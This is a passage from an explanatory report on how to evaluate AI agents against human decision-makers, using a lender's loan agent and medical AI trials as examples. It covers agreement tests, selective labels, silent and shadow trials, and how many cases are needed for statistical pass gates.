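The original test needs the same people to judge every item, which is awkward when 20 officers each judge different files. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the model's and measures whether the three now agree less. By default, the model passes if there is good evidence that disagreement has risen by no more than 10%. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which involved lending or prescribing. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset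 pairings, or in 95 when each model used the prompting method that suited it best.

One of those datasets, photographs to be sorted into categories, came with known right answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are good at sorting photographs. When people hardly agree, a model that answers at random can pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa.

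### Errors that everyone shares

An agent that passes either test is a good substitute for the people it was compared with, but those people may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the choice is between categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. Suppose 10 of the lender's 100 test files come from seasonal businesses, and all three officers wrongly refuse every one. An agent that makes the same mistake ties with the officers on all ten, while one that correctly approves the loans loses to each officer ten times.

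Having a few officers who see the mistake does not help much. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of people with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They also say that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human judgements.

An expert panel solves only part of the problem. If three officers are each right on 80% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90%, and with five officers, about 94%. But if all the officers learned the same wrong rule about seasonal accounts, even a panel of 50 would repeat the mistake.

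In breast screening, experts can often overlook the same signs of cancer. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found after a clear screening result. Radiologists could now see signs of cancer on 37 of them, although they knew the women had developed cancer, which makes signs easier to find. A system that had flagged those 37 mammograms at the time would have disagreed with the screening result and, in many cases, been right.

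A panel is more useful when it knows something the agent doesn't. The lender could let its panel phone the hotel about the bakery's contract. In the Nigerian study, the doctors who had only the notes and the physicians who had met the patients reached different verdicts on the same plans. Each panel member should give a separate verdict before the panel discusses a case, so that the lender knows which files they disagreed on. Members should not see the agent's answer before giving their verdicts, because it might sway them.

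### A trial of a machine deciding alone

The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues used a reference standard of this kind. It tested IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor reading the images. Ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye damage. Ordinary clinic staff took the system's photographs after about four hours' training. Expert photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scans of retinal thickness, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the disease.

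The researchers decided beforehand that the system had to find more than 85% of diseased patients and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It found 173 of 198 and cleared 556 of 621. After statistical adjustment, the rates were 87.2% and 90.7%, though the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate was 81.8%. A nearly identical system had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. In 2018, these results helped to persuade the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, to authorise IDx-DR as the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the company that developed the system.

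The thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. Human graders at the reading centre, working from photographs alone, had identified only 6 of them, while IDx-DR flagged 16. If the photographs had been the only standard, some of the system's correct answers could have been counted as errors.

Serious errors also need their own count, because an overall miss rate doesn't show how many of the misses were serious. In the trial, IDx-DR missed 25 patients with the disease, or about 13% of those who had it. By the photographic standard, 38 patients had disease that threatened their sight, and the system missed only one of them. When the researchers added the scans to the standard, the number of such patients rose to 51, and the system missed four.

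An agent's serious error rate depends on what the organisation divides the number of errors by. If two of 10,000 applications contain forged invoices and the lender's agent pays out on one of them, its serious error rate is 0.01% of all applications but 50% of the forged ones. The lender should report both figures. It should also decide which errors count as serious before the trial starts, so that somebody who wants the agent to pass cannot later call a mistake minor.

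An agent can also avoid serious errors by escalating nearly everything, so its serious-error rate means little without its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre had graded, because the images weren't good enough. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The system has escalated such patients properly if the clinic sends them to an eye doctor, but if nobody follows them up, the ten are missed cases and the share of diseased patients it found falls from 87% to 83%.

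IDx-DR decided alone, but it could only refer a patient to an eye doctor or advise another screening later, so a false alarm meant an unnecessary appointment. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a later rival product, with more than 1,200 patients and again with a reading centre's experts as the standard. Trials like these show whether a machine recognises disease, but they don't follow patients to see whether fewer of them go blind.

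### Outcomes and the loans nobody made

For the lender, the natural outcome to measure is repayment. It doesn't depend on an officer's opinion, but luck affects it. If 25 borrowers each have a 4% chance of defaulting, on average one will default, even if the lender was right to approve all 25. Outcomes are therefore a better test of groups of decisions than of single ones. They can also take years to learn. The bakery has five years to repay, so the lender would have to rely on early signs such as missed payments in the first six months.

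The harder problem is selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that tests on a bank's records measure a model's errors only among the people whom earlier decisions let in. Return to the balanced agent and its 1,000 applications, and suppose the defaults were as follows:

| Files | Number | Defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers and agent both approved | 855 | 30 |
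| Officers approved, agent refused | 45 | 6 |
| Officers refused, agent approved | 45 | Unknown |
| Officers and agent both refused | 55 | Unknown |

The officers approved 900 loans, and 36 (4%) defaulted. The agent would also have approved 900, including 45 that the officers declined. Of the 855 loans that both approved, 30 defaulted. The agent's default rate would therefore have been between 3.3%, if none of the other 45 had defaulted, and 8.3%, if all of them had. It would have been lower than the officers' rate only if fewer than 6 of the 45 had defaulted, which the repayment records can't show because those loans were never made.

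An agent that learns from those records has the same problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when applicants react to the model that assesses them, a model trained only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the one the lender should have reached.

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes, which credit analysts call "reject inference". According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), they extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones, or give some approved applicants more weight. This works if refused applicants resemble approved ones with similar records, but fails if an officer refused a loan because of something that isn't in the records, such as an evasive answer on the phone. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of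 expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For instance, if officers never approve a certain kind of business, there are no similar borrowers to extrapolate from.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that where the experts nearly always make the same decision, the model can treat that decision as the right answer. The weakness is again that the experts can share an error. If all the officers distrust applicants from one part of town, the model will treat their prejudiced decisions as correct.

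Another remedy is to compare lenient and strict officers. If files are assigned to officers roughly at random, a lenient officer will approve some applicants a strict one would have refused, and those loans show whether such applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and tests it on 10,459 approved home loans. The researchers knew the outcome of every loan and simulated refusals by hiding some of the outcomes. The method also reveals little about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

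The most direct way to find out whether these applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. The lender could pick at random 20 of the 45 applicants whom the agent would approve and the officers would not, and lend each a smaller sum, say $10,000. This would put up to $200,000 at risk, which is reasonable for loans on which careful people disagree but reckless for applications with signs of fraud. In medicine, a doctor could not ethically renew a dangerous prescription to see what happens.

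### Outcomes in breast screening

Selective labels are less of a problem in cancer screening, because a cancer that radiologists miss will often become apparent later. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear result and before the next screening. The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers as its main measure. Its final results, published in January 2026 by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, cover about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

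In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI system therefore influenced how many radiologists read a mammogram and where they looked, but it never decided alone.

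There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new method as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in this rate. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the method passed, but the observed fall of 12% could be due to chance. Screening in the AI group also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

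Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. The second figure is ambiguous on its own, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. It is more reassuring because interval cancers did not increase and included fewer large and aggressive tumours. If the researchers had judged the AI method by its agreement with two radiologists, the extra cancers would have counted as disagreements.

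MASAI's final results came almost five years after the trial began, partly because the researchers followed every woman for two years. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026) that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with an AI system for most mammograms, but a hospital that wanted to remove the first one as well would need a different trial.

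## Running the agent silently on live cases

The AI system in the MASAI trial could affect patients from the first day. A silent trial comes earlier, before the agent's decisions have any effect. Small mistakes in the set-up can make an agent look better than it is, but most of them can be detected in the trial's data.

### Before the first case

Before the trial, the lender fixes the version of the model, the written instructions, the tools, the policy documents the agent can search and any thresholds, and it stores the version numbers with every decision. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new models, organisations adjust their instructions and document collections change. If any of this happens halfway through the trial, the agreement rate is an average over two different agents. Such a change usually shows up as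 a sudden jump on one date, whereas a change in the mix of applicants tends to build up over weeks. To detect such changes, the lender can also run the agent on the same 50 old files every week. A language model's answers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the lender should measure that variation first.

The lender may repair a faulty agent, but the repaired agent needs to be tested on new cases. After Kwong and colleagues traced their kidney model's failure to the format of the images, they retrained it on the old data plus the data from the first silent trial, then ran a second silent trial on new scans. Testing it again on the first trial's patients would have meant little, because the model had already learned from them.

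Next, the lender writes a test plan that sets limits on false approvals and false refusals, defines serious errors, fixes the trial's dates and names the groups of cases to report separately, such as first-time borrowers, renewals and seasonal businesses. Without a plan, somebody can search the results for a flattering figure. Suppose the agent is no better than the officers in any group, and the lender compares them on 20 groups, using a statistical test that wrongly reports an improvement 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that the agent will seem better in at least one group. A reader should be suspicious of any headline result for a group or measure that the plan doesn't mention.

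### While the cases come in

The agent should receive each application when the officer does, with the same gaps and delays. An archived file may include corrected accounts that the owner sent after an officer rang to query them, which gives the agent an advantage it won't have in real use. Signs of this are a document dated later than the decision, or a score that drops as soon as the agent moves to live cases. A test labelled "shadow mode" may not use live data. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses the term for an evaluation in which the model worked through 493 past hospital admissions.

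Live data also show how many cases the agent fails to decide. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that three institutions in New York and Munich have used for silent trials of AI models that read tissue slides. The software records every case it finds, so researchers can count failed runs and late answers as well as right and wrong ones. Suppose the lender's agent answers 460 of the month's 500 applications, fails on the other 40 because it can't read scanned bank statements, and agrees with the officers on 423. Its agreement rate is 92% on the applications it answered but only 85% on all 500. If most of the 40 come from small shops that keep paper records, the higher figure leaves out a whole class of customer. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also counting how often a model meets patients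 it was not built to handle.

The agent must record its decision before the officer does, in a log that nobody can edit. Otherwise it may read the officer's work before deciding. If an officer notes at noon that the hotel intends to renew its contract, and the agent reads the bakery's file at midnight, its approval may only repeat the officer's reasoning. The lender can use the times in the log to check for this. If the agent agrees with the officer much more often on files it read after the officer had finished, it has probably been copying.

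Officers must not see the agent's answers either, because a visible answer can distort agreement. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 research staff graded side effects from cancer patients' notes, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI system's suggestions on the screen. On one set of notes, the suggestions raised agreement between the staff from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The share of grades they got right rose only from 80% to 84%, which may have been chance, although the share of notes they graded entirely correctly rose from 19% to 26%. Gallifant and colleagues think that staff anchored on the suggestions.

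Some trials described as silent are only partly so. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital decided how to prepare patients for surgery before they put their question to a chatbot and read its answer. The answer came too late to influence that decision but could still influence the next one. The same staff also judged whether the chatbot's advice matched their own, and they may have read an ambiguous answer generously.

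If officers see the agent's answers before deciding, their agreement with it will tend to rise over the weeks even though the agent hasn't changed. Agreement might also rise because officers are getting better, so the lender needs a stricter check. For a random tenth of applications, it can save a copy of the file and run the agent on the copy only after the officer has decided, so that nobody can see the answer in advance. If agreement is clearly lower on that tenth, officers are seeing the agent's answers on the other applications before they decide.

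*Transforming sepsis management* notes that a silent system may withhold information that could help a patient, which complicates consent. If the agent flags black stools that the doctor has missed in a patient on apixaban, few people would defend keeping quiet to protect the data. A hospital can have a clinician outside the treating team review the most dangerous disagreements every day, with permission to intervene. If the clinician intervenes, the agent's and doctor's decisions can still be compared because both are already logged, but the patient's later outcome has to be left out of the analysis.

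### Judging the results

Once both decisions are in the log, a third party judges the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Without that sample, errors that the agent and officer share would go undetected. In the earlier example, the agent agreed with the officers on 910 of 1,000 applications. Suppose a senior officer from another branch reads all 90 disagreements and finds the agent wrong on 50. She also reads a random 100 of the agreements and finds both sides wrong on 5. That suggests about 46 errors among the 910 agreements, so the agent made roughly 96 errors in total, nearly twice the 50 found among the disagreements. With a sample of only 100, the number of shared errors could plausibly be anywhere between 15 and 100.

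The judge should see the two decisions in random order without knowing which is the agent's. The lender can check whether she can tell them apart by asking her to guess. If she usually guesses right, perhaps because the agent writes longer explanations, her verdicts may partly reflect her view of AI.

The lender then links decisions to outcomes, so that the trial doesn't rest only on opinions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted on admission how long each child would stay. It ran on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them each month with the actual lengths of stay. Length of stay is easy to look up. When outcomes are harder to trace, the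 lender should report the share of decisions it linked to outcomes in each group. If it finds repayment records for 95% of renewals but only 60% of first-time loans, the loans without records may have gone worse than the rest.

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because outcomes depend on what the humans did. Suppose an agent silently predicts that a patient will deteriorate. The doctor independently reaches the same view and treats the patient, who recovers. In the data, the agent's correct warning looks like a false alarm. Kwong and colleagues faced a related difficulty because they counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and the decision to operate depended partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

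Finally, the lender reports results for each group in its plan, with the number of cases behind every figure. In the second kidney trial, the model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any. But it caught 100% among girls based on only six obstructed kidneys, and 100% among children with swelling on both sides based on only one. The evidence of a difference in false alarms was firmer. The model correctly cleared 60% of unobstructed kidneys in children with swelling on the right, but only 48% in those with swelling on the left.

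### What silent trials in hospitals have found

Campanella and colleagues report that a recent scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a topic, found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI across 16 countries. To their knowledge, theirs was the only one of the 75 to test a model that reads routinely stained tissue slides. Lana Tikhomirov and Melissa McCradden of Adelaide University were among the reviewers. The university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Some studies concentrated on technical scores that were not clinically useful. Others reported the bare minimum and left out how the model performed in a clinical setting.

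Silent trials have no formal guidelines, though McCradden leads an international project, CANAIRI, that is writing some. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also describes inconsistent terms and very different study designs. A supplier's claim that its agent passed a silent trial therefore means little until the buyer has seen how the supplier ran the trial.

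The kidney trial is unusually informative because the researchers found the cause of the failure and then tested the repair. It also shows how a single score can mislead. Kwong and colleagues had set the model's threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would do the most harm. On the first silent trial's 523 scans, the model marked every kidney as obstructed. It caught all 136 that were, which would look excellent in isolation, but it also flagged the other 387, so its results could not have helped a hospital decide which children needed surgery.

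| Test | Ranking score (1 is perfect) | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past cases | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, images in the old format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the second trial, the ranking score was slightly higher than on past cases, but the model cleared only 54% of the kidneys that needed no surgery, compared with 69% before. It also caught more of the obstructed kidneys, so part of the difference comes from where the threshold fell. The share cleared matters more than the ranking score to families hoping to avoid further invasive tests.

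Gallifant and colleagues recently reported a silent trial of a system built on a language model. The system reads the notes of patients who take immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. It looks for six of these side effects, including inflammation of the heart and lungs, and records how severe each one is and whether the clinician attributes it to the drug. Several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini handle different parts of the task. They detect and grade each side effect three times, and another copy settles any differences.

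On 263 past notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. From May to July 2025, the system ran silently each morning on newly written notes, 884 in all, and scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Its severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of the notes.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The live scores combine detection with judgements about cause and certainty, so they are not strictly comparable with the 0.92. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, but the assistant labelled the remaining 782 alone. Gallifant and colleagues did not set a sample size in advance or blind the data collection or analysis. They attribute the decline to newer note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range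 of patients, but unlike the kidney team, they did not test these explanations. Running the model on all 884 notes cost about $18.50, so hospitals that want better silent trials of such systems should probably spend more on a second reader.

### Parallel runs and challengers in banks

The banking version of the silent trial is the champion-challenger test, in which the current system (the champion) makes the decisions while a new one (the challenger) assesses the same cases. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes this arrangement for scoring small businesses in Malaysia from their bank statements. When a challenger consistently does better, bank officers receive an automatic notification and review the results before promoting the challenger.

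The same article also describes an arrangement in which an older scorecard and a newer model both rate each applicant, and the worse rating counts. The newer model isn't running silently, because it can make an applicant's rating worse. Since a "parallel run" may or may not be silent, readers have to check which system's ratings the bank used.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a financial institution's test of a new system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. One model flags suspicious accounts, and a language model explains each flag. During a month of live use, a larger share of the system's alerts proved genuine than under the institution's existing rules. The system also found mules that the rules had missed, without a proportional increase in the analysts' work.

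The result is encouraging, but the test was not silent, because three analysts read the language model's reasons for suspicion before deciding whether the new alerts were genuine. They said its explanations gave them clear guidance, so some of the gain could come from persuasion. The comparison also leaves out the mules that both systems missed. A silent version would mix alerts from the two systems, remove the explanations and labels, and add a random sample of accounts that neither had flagged.

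*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes that a new model score transactions alongside the existing rules for three to six months without changing any decisions. The institution would count how many more genuine cases the model found and how much the number of alerts changed. This is still only a plan, and the developers tested the model on synthetic data.

### What silence cannot show

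A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the agent's output. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model had commented on clinicians' notes. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits. A silent trial could have found those too, but it could not have shown that 67 harmful recommendations would end up in the final notes, or that clinicians would change nothing in 62% of visits. A silent trial also can't measure whether patients do better, which is why Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a language model.

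The agent may also create work that appears only after it goes live. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a bank introduced a model that closed some money-laundering alerts before investigators reached them. One investigator said the model saved a lot of effort and smoothed out a monthly glut of alerts, but worried that staff would have to reopen alerts the model had closed when those alerts came up in later investigations. In a silent trial, investigators would have handled every alert themselves, so they would have had no alerts closed by the model to reopen.

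Customers respond as well. Once small businesses learn that the agent treats reliance on one customer as a risk, some will find new customers and others will rearrange their invoices to hide the problem. Fraudsters will look for weaknesses in the agent, whereas in a silent trial they are still trying to fool the officer. *FraudBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most public fraud data, which consist of labelled transactions. These records can test whether a model recognises fraud, but not whether an agent talking to a fraudster will misuse its access to accounts. FraudBench instead gives the agent a simulated bank, with accounts it can change and policies it must follow, and exposes it to ten kinds of fraud.

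### When agent and officer take different paths

The comparison so far assumes that the agent and the officer judge the same file. But many agents gather information in several steps, and what they request at one step determines what they know at the next. In a silent trial, no one acts on their requests.

The bakery has about $24,000 a year to cover loan repayments of $15,300. Without the hotel's business, it would have about $15,000. The officer asks the owner for recent sales figures, which show that new shop customers bring in another $6,000 a year. Even without the hotel, the bakery would then have $21,000, or 1.37 times the repayments. The lender requires 1.25, so the officer approves the loan. The agent would have asked for the hotel contract instead, then approved the loan if the contract renews automatically and refused it otherwise. But the lender never sends the agent's request,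 so it doesn't learn whether the contract renews or what the agent would have decided.

The lender still has to put something in the log, and the entry depends on how it continues the trial:

| What the agent receives next | Agent's final decision | Entry in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sales figures the officer requested | Approve | Agreement, though the officer did the investigating |
| Nothing | Refuse, because the risk remains unexplained | Disagreement, though in real use the agent would have had the contract |
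| An invented contract that renews | Approve | Agreement, because of the invention |
| An invented contract that expires | Refuse | Disagreement, because of the invention |

The agent's quality is the same in all four rows. The lender could drop such cases and count only those in which the agent and the officer asked for the same things, but few may remain. If they choose the same next step 80% of the time, they will make the same first four choices in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. Those cases will mostly be straightforward, so the agreement rate among them will make the agent look better than it is.

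A better method is to compare single steps. At each point in the officer's work, the lender gives the agent the file as it then stood, records what the agent would do next, and then continues with what the officer actually did. A third party judges whether the agent's step, such as asking for the hotel contract, was sensible, even though the officer asked for something else. This method doesn't test whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes, because each step starts from the officer's file rather than from the results of the agent's earlier choices.

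When a step only gathers information, the lender can carry out the agent's request as well as the officer's. It could pull a second credit report, or ask the owner for both the sales figures and the contract, and give the officer only the documents the officer requested. The agent can then finish its own investigation, though this takes some of the owner's time. The lender can't do the same for steps that change something, such as paying out a loan.

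A simulated customer could answer the agent's questions instead, but these answers may be too easy to work with, as Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients. *AI as an intervention* recommends using off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. It uses past cases to estimate what would have happened if people had followed the agent's choices. If some officers asked businesses like the bakery for contracts, their cases are evidence about the agent's path. The estimate is weak when few past cases match the whole path, and biased when officers asked for contracts because of suspicions they never wrote down.

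The lender can test whole investigations only when the agent's requests reach real customers. It can allow this at the approval stage, with an officer checking each request before it goes out. Until then, a multi-step agent's high rate of agreement with officers on final decisions may mostly reflect how well it reads files that officers have already completed.

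## How many cases are enough

The lender's silent trial produces about 500 pairs of decisions a month. Suppose a third party has judged the first 100 and found no error by the agent. An agent that is wrong in 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of making no mistakes in those 100, so the clean record doesn't rule out an error rate of 1%. The number of cases the lender needs depends on how low an error rate it wants to claim and how sure it wants to be.

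### Confidence limits and the rule of three

If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean cases is 0.97^100, or just under 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. By convention, statisticians doubt an error rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, so they call 3% the 95% upper confidence limit. If many lenders calculated limits this way, at least 95% of the limits would be no lower than the true rate. This does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below 3%, which would also depend on what the lender knew beforehand.

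For n cases, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

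| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Time at 500 applications a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 6 days |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2 weeks |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2.5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises a misreading of the rule, that 3 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future run of cases. After 250 clean cases, the true error rate could still be 1.2%, and at that rate there is a 35% chance of more than three errors in the next 250. Software may also report a higher limit than the rule gives. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the limit, instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 250 clean cases from 1.2% to about 1.5%.

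Once an error occurs, the lender needs more cases to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for testing an AI controller in simulation. To show with 90% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

All these figures also assume that the judge notices every error.

### What a 250-case gate lets through

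A gate is often based on the observed agreement rate alone, without the confidence limit. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI system in one of the state's prescribing pilots must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests. The system may disagree at most four times, because five disagreements would bring the rate to exactly 98%.

The binomial formula gives the chance that an agent passes. If its true disagreement rate is p, the chance of exactly k disagreements in n cases is

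C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the disagreements. For an agent with a true agreement rate of 98%, p is 0.02 and the chance of exactly four disagreements in 250 cases is 17.7%. Adding the chances of zero, one, two and three gives 43.9%. The table compares this gate with a stricter one that allows only one disagreement.

| True agreement rate | Passes if at most 4 disagreements are allowed | Passes if at most 1 is allowed |
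| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 2.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 28.6% |
| 99.5% | 99.1% | 64.4% |

The first gate stops most agents whose true agreement is 96%, but it passes nearly half of those at exactly 98%. If an agent passes with four disagreements, the 95% upper limit on its true disagreement rate is about 3.6%, so the lender can claim only that its true agreement is at least about 96.4%. To show with 95% confidence that true agreement is above 98%, the lender would have to use the stricter gate, which rejects most agents whose true agreement is 99%.

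The Utah pilot's next gate requires more than 99% agreement over 1,000 requests. An agent whose true agreement rate is 98% has only about a 0.5% chance of passing. The stricter test makes up for much of the first gate's leniency, but by then physicians are reviewing the requests after the fact.

An agent can also fail a strict gate because of the doctor's mistakes. If the doctor is right on 97% of cases, even a perfect agent has a 13% chance of passing the first gate.

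### Choosing the length from the costs

A gate can pass a poor agent or fail a good one. Changing the number of disagreements allowed makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Making both rarer requires more cases or more informative ones.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which discusses how to test AI systems, sets limits in advance on the risk of passing a system that fails too often and the risk of rejecting one that is good enough. It considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. If the lender permits 2% disagreement and expects 1%, it needs about 1,275 cases and should allow up to 17 disagreements. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 2% then has a 5% chance of passing, and an agent with a rate of 1% has a 10% chance of failing. If the lender wanted to exclude only agents with a rate of 4% or worse, about 240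 cases would be enough to keep both risks the same.

The right length also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent is poor, with 96% agreement, and an 80% chance that it is good, with 99%. Reviewing a case costs $20, failing a good agent costs $40,000 in lost savings, and passing a poor one costs $200,000. A gate of 250 cases that allows five disagreements fails a good agent 4.12% of the time and passes a poor one 6.33% of the time. Its expected cost is

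0.8 × 0.0412 × $40,000 + 0.2 × 0.0633 × $200,000 + 250 × $20 = about $8,850.

Of the three lengths, 250 cases is the cheapest. The best gate with 100 cases costs about $13,800, and the best with 500 costs about $10,800. If passing a poor agent costs $2 million, however, the 500-case gate becomes the cheapest, at about $12,700, and the lender should allow nine disagreements in the 500 cases.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs the same two mistakes, releasing an unsafe system and delaying a safe one, to work out how long an error-free run should be. Suppose the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start. The tester then needs a result that shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% this strongly takes 915 error-free cases.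 It takes 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower. Kaur works in a vendor's research lab, but the mathematics is elementary and standard.

The further an agent's error rate is below the permitted rate, the fewer cases experts need to judge before approving it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one AI component drafts an answer and another scores it. Answers with high enough scores go out without human review, and the rest go to an expert. Before the system is released, experts judge a sample of the answers that would have gone out without review. Cho and Sun show that the number of judgements needed rises with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the permitted one, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. They also prove that, in the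 worst case, neither choosing the cases more cleverly nor running the AI more often without expert judgements can avoid this increase.

The method was tested on questions about financial reports, with a permitted error rate of 5%. As experts judged more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The share rose because the extra judgements made it possible to show which answers were safe to release, not because the system improved during the trial. Simpler rules, which trusted answers with consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

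### Comparing the agent with people

A fixed target such as 98% doesn't reflect how well people do the job. In a non-inferiority test, the lender instead tries to show that if the agent does worse than the lender's officers, the difference is no larger than a margin chosen in advance. The MASAI breast-screening trial used this kind of test to try to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers.

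An ordinary test for a difference is a poor substitute because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a third party reviews 50 files and finds that the agent alone was wrong on five and the officer alone on two. The agent's error rate is six points higher, yet the difference is not statistically significant. If the lender could then call the two equivalent, it would benefit from collecting too little evidence.

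In a silent trial, the agent and the officer judge the same files, so only the files where exactly one of them is wrong affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose that of 800 files, only the agent was wrong on 22 and only the officer on 18. The agent's error rate is then higher by 4/800, or 0.5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference typically varies by chance, is about √(22 + 18)/800, or 0.79 points. The 95% upper limit on the difference is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.79 = 1.8 points, so the agent would pass with a margin of two points but not one.

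The lender can estimate the number of files it needs with

n = 6.2 × d / m²

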